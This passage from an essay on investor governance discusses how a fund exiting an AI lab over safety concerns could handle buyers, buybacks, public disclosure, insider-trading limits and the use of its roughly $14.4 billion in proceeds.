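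The lab may also have a say in who buys the shares. When FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. A worried investor who is selling could ask the lab to reject buyers who want it to abandon its safety rules.

If the fund sold its shares back to the lab, the lab would have to pay with its own cash. Buying the whole stake would take $14.4 billion of the $20 billion the lab is trying to raise. That would slow the lab far more than if the fund refused to invest $1 billion, and no new owner would receive the votes. A growing lab would almost certainly refuse, but one that badly wanted to remove a director who criticized it might buy back part of the stake.

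### Whether to publish the reasons

If the fund leaves quietly, it loses most of the benefit of leaving, since outsiders learn almost nothing from an unexplained sale. It should normally show the lab its reasons before publishing them and allow a week or two for corrections, because a factual error would let the lab dismiss the whole statement. The fund should publish what it asked for, when it asked and what the lab did, but leave out details that would help someone misuse a model. It should also disclose how much money it made, so that readers can judge its motives.

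The order of events matters if the lab is publicly traded. Norges Bank sells its shares before announcing an exclusion, so that the news doesn't lower the price it gets. A fund with a director on the lab's board usually can't do this. If it knows about a failed safety test that would move the share price, selling before the public finds out is illegal insider trading. The director may have to resign first, and the fund may have to wait until the information is public or out of date, by which time the price may have fallen.

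Investors bound by confidentiality agreements can still announce that they left over safety and that an agreement prevents them from explaining further. Anyone joining a lab's board now could avoid this problem by negotiating the right to publish a short statement when they leave, after a lawyer has checked it for trade secrets.

### What to do with the proceeds

Most of the $14.4 billion would belong to the fund's clients, so its managers could not simply give it away. If the stake originally cost $2 billion and the managers keep a fifth of profits, as is common in private funds, their share would be about $2.5 billion. They could spend that on safety research, public campaigns, or help for people AI has already harmed. Keeping it would be hard to defend if they think the profit came from endangering others.

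Reinvesting the clients' money carelessly could undo part of the exit. If the investor put the remaining $11.9 billion or so into a fund that tracks the MSCI World index, roughly $2.4 billion would go into the seven AI-heavy companies that make up about a fifth of the index. That may be acceptable to an investor who left one lab because of its misconduct. But an investor who left because the whole industry is moving too fast would need a different index, and should tell clients beforehand that it may earn less.
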